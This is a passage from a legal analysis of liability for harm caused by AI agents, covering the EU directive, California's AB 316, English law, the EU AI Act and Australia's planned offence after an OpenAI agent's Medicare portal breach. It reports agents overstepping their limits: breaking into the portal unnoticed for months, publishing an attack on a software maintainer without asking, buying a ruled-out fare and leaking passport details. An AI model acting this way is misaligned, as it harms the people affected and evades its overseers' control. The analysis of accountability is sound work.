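**The manufacturer's control.** The old rules treated a manufacturer's control over a product as ending when the product left the factory. Under the new directive, a manufacturer that can still supply software updates keeps control, and a court can judge the product's safety at the time that control ended. The provider of an AI agent in the cloud may keep control for as long as the service runs. It cannot escape liability by showing that its own later update introduced the defect, or that the product became unsafe because it failed to supply a necessary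 update.

A manufacturer has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. Member states may exclude this defence in some circumstances. Where it is available, a provider would struggle to argue that nobody knew AI agents could ignore instructions, though it might argue that nobody knew about a particular technical fault.

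**Proof.** The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If she presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which for an AI agent would include its logs. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence
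- the product did not comply with mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered
- an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage

A further presumption applies when a case is so technical that the claimant faces excessive difficulty proving it, even after disclosure. She then only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes it. This should help someone who can show what an AI agent did but cannot explain why the model did it.

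The directive is least helpful on which losses can be recovered, because it compensates individuals only for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data.

| What the AI agent does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Overlooks an allergy when ordering a woman's meals, and she needs hospital treatment | Yes, for personal injury |
| Deletes the only copies of a family's photographs | Yes, for the loss of private data |
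| Deletes a company's customer records | No. Companies cannot claim, and the directive excludes data that people use for professional purposes |
| Buys the ticket that Ilse had ruled out | No, because her loss is purely financial |
| Sends Marek's passport details to the reseller | Not for the loss of privacy alone, though the GDPR has its own right to compensation |
| Rejects a job applicant because of her age | Not for discrimination alone |

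Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, which could matter for companion chatbots. But shopping, booking and office agents are more likely to waste money or disclose information than to injure anyone. A provider cannot use its terms of service to exclude liability under the directive, but the directive imposes no liability for most of these losses.

The directive also would not have applied to something like the Medicare breach, because OpenAI's agent was internal and a manufacturer is not liable for a product it never placed on the market or put into service.

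### The autonomy defence

California's AB 316 addresses a narrower problem by barring defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Its broad definition of AI plainly includes agents, since it covers engineered or automated systems that vary in their autonomy and work out from their input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments.

The statute leaves other defences in place, so a defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. If Ilse sued her provider in California, for example, the provider could not defend itself by arguing that the software chose the non-refundable fare on its own. But it could argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the choice, or that Ilse had carelessly switched off the confirmation prompts.

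The argument that AB 316 forbids and the argument about foreseeability can rest on much the same evidence, that the software behaved unpredictably. Only the foreseeability argument requires the court to examine what the defendant knew and did. AB 316 therefore keeps attention on people and companies, but it creates no new duty and does not guarantee that anyone will be liable. Yao notes that the law also does not settle how to divide responsibility between the user and the developer.

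In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 statement reaches a similar position without legislation. A company cannot be vicariously liable for an AI agent the way it can be for an employee, because vicarious liability requires a wrong by another person and AI has no legal personality. A claimant would instead have to show that the company or its staff were careless, or use another ground such as contract.

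Product liability is also less certain in England than under the new EU directive. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies to "goods", and it is doubtful whether this includes software supplied without a physical product. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statements do not bind judges but can influence them. In 2019 the High Court adopted the Taskforce's analysis of cryptoassets within weeks of its publication.

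The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022 covered claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In certain cases, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system produced. The proposal could have helped people claim for discrimination and some financial losses, which the Product Liability Directive does not cover. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year. Fault-based claims therefore still depend on each member state's law.

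### Roles under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates companies in advance and does not give victims a right to compensation. Its main roles are the provider and the deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers, so Ilse has no deployer's duties. An employer using the same agent for business trips would be a deployer.

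The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their providers must manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

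The last of these changes is easy to overlook with an AI agent. Suppose a company buys an agent to arrange interviews, and a manager also asks it to pick the ten best candidates. Nobody has altered the software, but the company may have turned a scheduling system into a recruitment system and become its provider. The company would then need technical knowledge of the system that only the supplier has.

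If a system breaks one of these rules, and the rule was meant to prevent the damage a victim suffered, she can also rely on the Product Liability Directive's presumption that the system was defective. But a wrong holiday booking would not usually involve a high-risk system, and the act largely excludes research and testing before release. That exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so an internal agent that reaches live government websites would be a difficult case.

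### Proposals for dividing responsibility

Yao thinks existing tort law is adequate if courts first identify how the user and the AI agent were working together. Yao distinguishes three types of interaction, each with its own body of law.

| Interaction | What happens | Law that Yao would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | The person controls each step | Product defects and failure to warn |
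| Collaborative planning | The person sets a goal and the software plans the steps, or the software recommends a plan and the person carries it out | Independent contractors, professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation |
| Autonomous drift | The software changes its intermediate goals or takes unapproved steps without checking with the user | Employees on a "frolic", and strict product liability |

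*Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 US case, is an example of the second form of collaborative planning. The lawyers relied on ChatGPT for legal authorities and filed a brief citing court decisions it had invented, but they chose to file the brief and should have checked it.

The types apply to stages of an interaction, so one incident can involve more than one type. The coding agent that attacked the software maintainer was collaborating with its operator when it received a broad task, but publishing the attack without asking looks more like drift. A court could therefore consider the operator's carelessness in granting so much freedom separately from the provider's failure to require confirmation.

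Yao would also hold developers to a "Reasonable Agent" standard. The AI agent would have to check its limits before acting, disclose uncertainty, confirm changes of plan with the user and keep a log that investigators can use. The provider would probably fail the first requirement in the forbidden booking, since the agent bought a fare Ilse had ruled out.

The proposal's main weakness is that collaboration is hard to distinguish from drift. AI agents routinely change their intermediate goals, as when a search for a flight leads to a search for a hotel. Providers will be responsible for nearly everything if every unapproved change counts as drift, and users will be if a broad goal counts as approval. The proposal also focuses on the user's relationship with the AI agent, so it does little to help Marek, who never used the agent.

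Regulators or courts could use the five-level scale in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* to make part of this decision before anything goes wrong. They might expect stronger precautions as an AI agent takes over more of the planning, such as closer monitoring at the levels where the agent itself interprets the goal. Companies would then know their duties when they chose the design, whereas Yao's categories can be applied only after someone has examined the log.

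An agent's level of autonomy is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. An agent that plans a music playlist without supervision may be almost harmless, while one that asks for approval before changing a patient's medication can still persuade a tired nurse to approve a mistake. The level also describes how the system generally works, which may not be how it behaved during the disputed step. A company would also have a reason to claim the lowest level it could.

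### Proposals for prevention and tracing

Nannini and colleagues would have the provider of an AI agent identify the actions the agent can take outside its own software, such as sending messages, making payments or changing records. The provider's duties would depend on those actions and the people they affect. The EU AI Act does not define "agent", but this approach does not need a definition, because a payment would require the same safeguards whether the provider called its product an agent, an assistant or a browser.

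This is a better guide to risk than autonomy alone, and a company can act on it before release. Its weakness is that a routine action can have serious and unexpected effects. The Medicare agent had to send requests to websites for its research, and it broke into the portal by sending requests too. A list that included "searches public websites" would have been accurate but would not have revealed the danger. The provider would also need limits on how the agent performed each action, and a way to detect when it exceeded them.

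Reed and colleagues propose dividing regulatory duties along the supply chain. A model developer would have to help manage the risks that its customers cannot see, instead of leaving compliance to the business that uses the AI agent. For example, an employer cannot test how a rented model was trained, but the developer can tell the employer which instructions the model tends not to follow.

Sharing duties works less well for risks that appear only when several companies' products run together, because every supplier might honestly report that its own part was safe. Shared duties can also lead each company to blame the next, unless the law lets the victim recover everything from one of them and leaves the companies to divide the cost. The Product Liability Directive does this, but only for the losses it covers.

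The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield advocates registering AI agents. If each agent had to identify its registered owner, registration would help a victim find someone to sue. Services Australia might then have learned in June, instead of September, whose software had entered its portal.

OpenAI was easy to identify once the breach came to light, but the criminal law still gave no clear answer. People who release AI agents for fraud would have little reason to register them, and an agent that gets around a website's controls might also fail to identify itself. Registration would therefore be most effective if banks, online shops and other services refused to deal with unregistered agents.

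### Australia's response

Australia plans to change both regulation and criminal law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator would be able to penalise AI companies that breach mandatory safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. The government announced the plan in November and has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach.

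That review, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, concludes that OpenAI's first disclosure was inadequate in both timing and method. It recommends that the government consider compulsory reporting within a fixed time. A separate California statute, SB 53, already requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents.

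Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome compulsory reporting. Reporting would be relatively cheap for a company that already knows about an incident, but finding one can be expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing its records, using about 7,000 specialised processors. A smaller developer could not afford this, and would have little reason to look for incidents if the reporting deadline started only when it discovered one. The law would therefore also need to require a reasonable level of monitoring.

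A company that developed an AI model would commit the proposed criminal offence if the model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone intended the break-in or knew about it. Australia already has a similar offence for companies that fail to prevent bribery of foreign officials, with a defence for those that had adequate procedures.

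In the Medicare case, the court could have asked why OpenAI had let an agent without the usual safeguards onto the live internet, and why nobody noticed the breach for almost two months. Those questions are easier to answer than whether the company intended the access, and they are fairer to a developer that took sensible precautions and had a failure anyway.

The offence would still need a workable definition of reasonable steps, which is difficult to write when nobody has a reliable method of preventing this behaviour. As proposed, it covers the company that developed the model but may miss a deployer that removed the safeguards or gave an AI agent far more access than it needed. A criminal penalty would not by itself compensate the owner of the cryptocurrency wallet, who would still have to bring a civil claim to recover the money the model spent.
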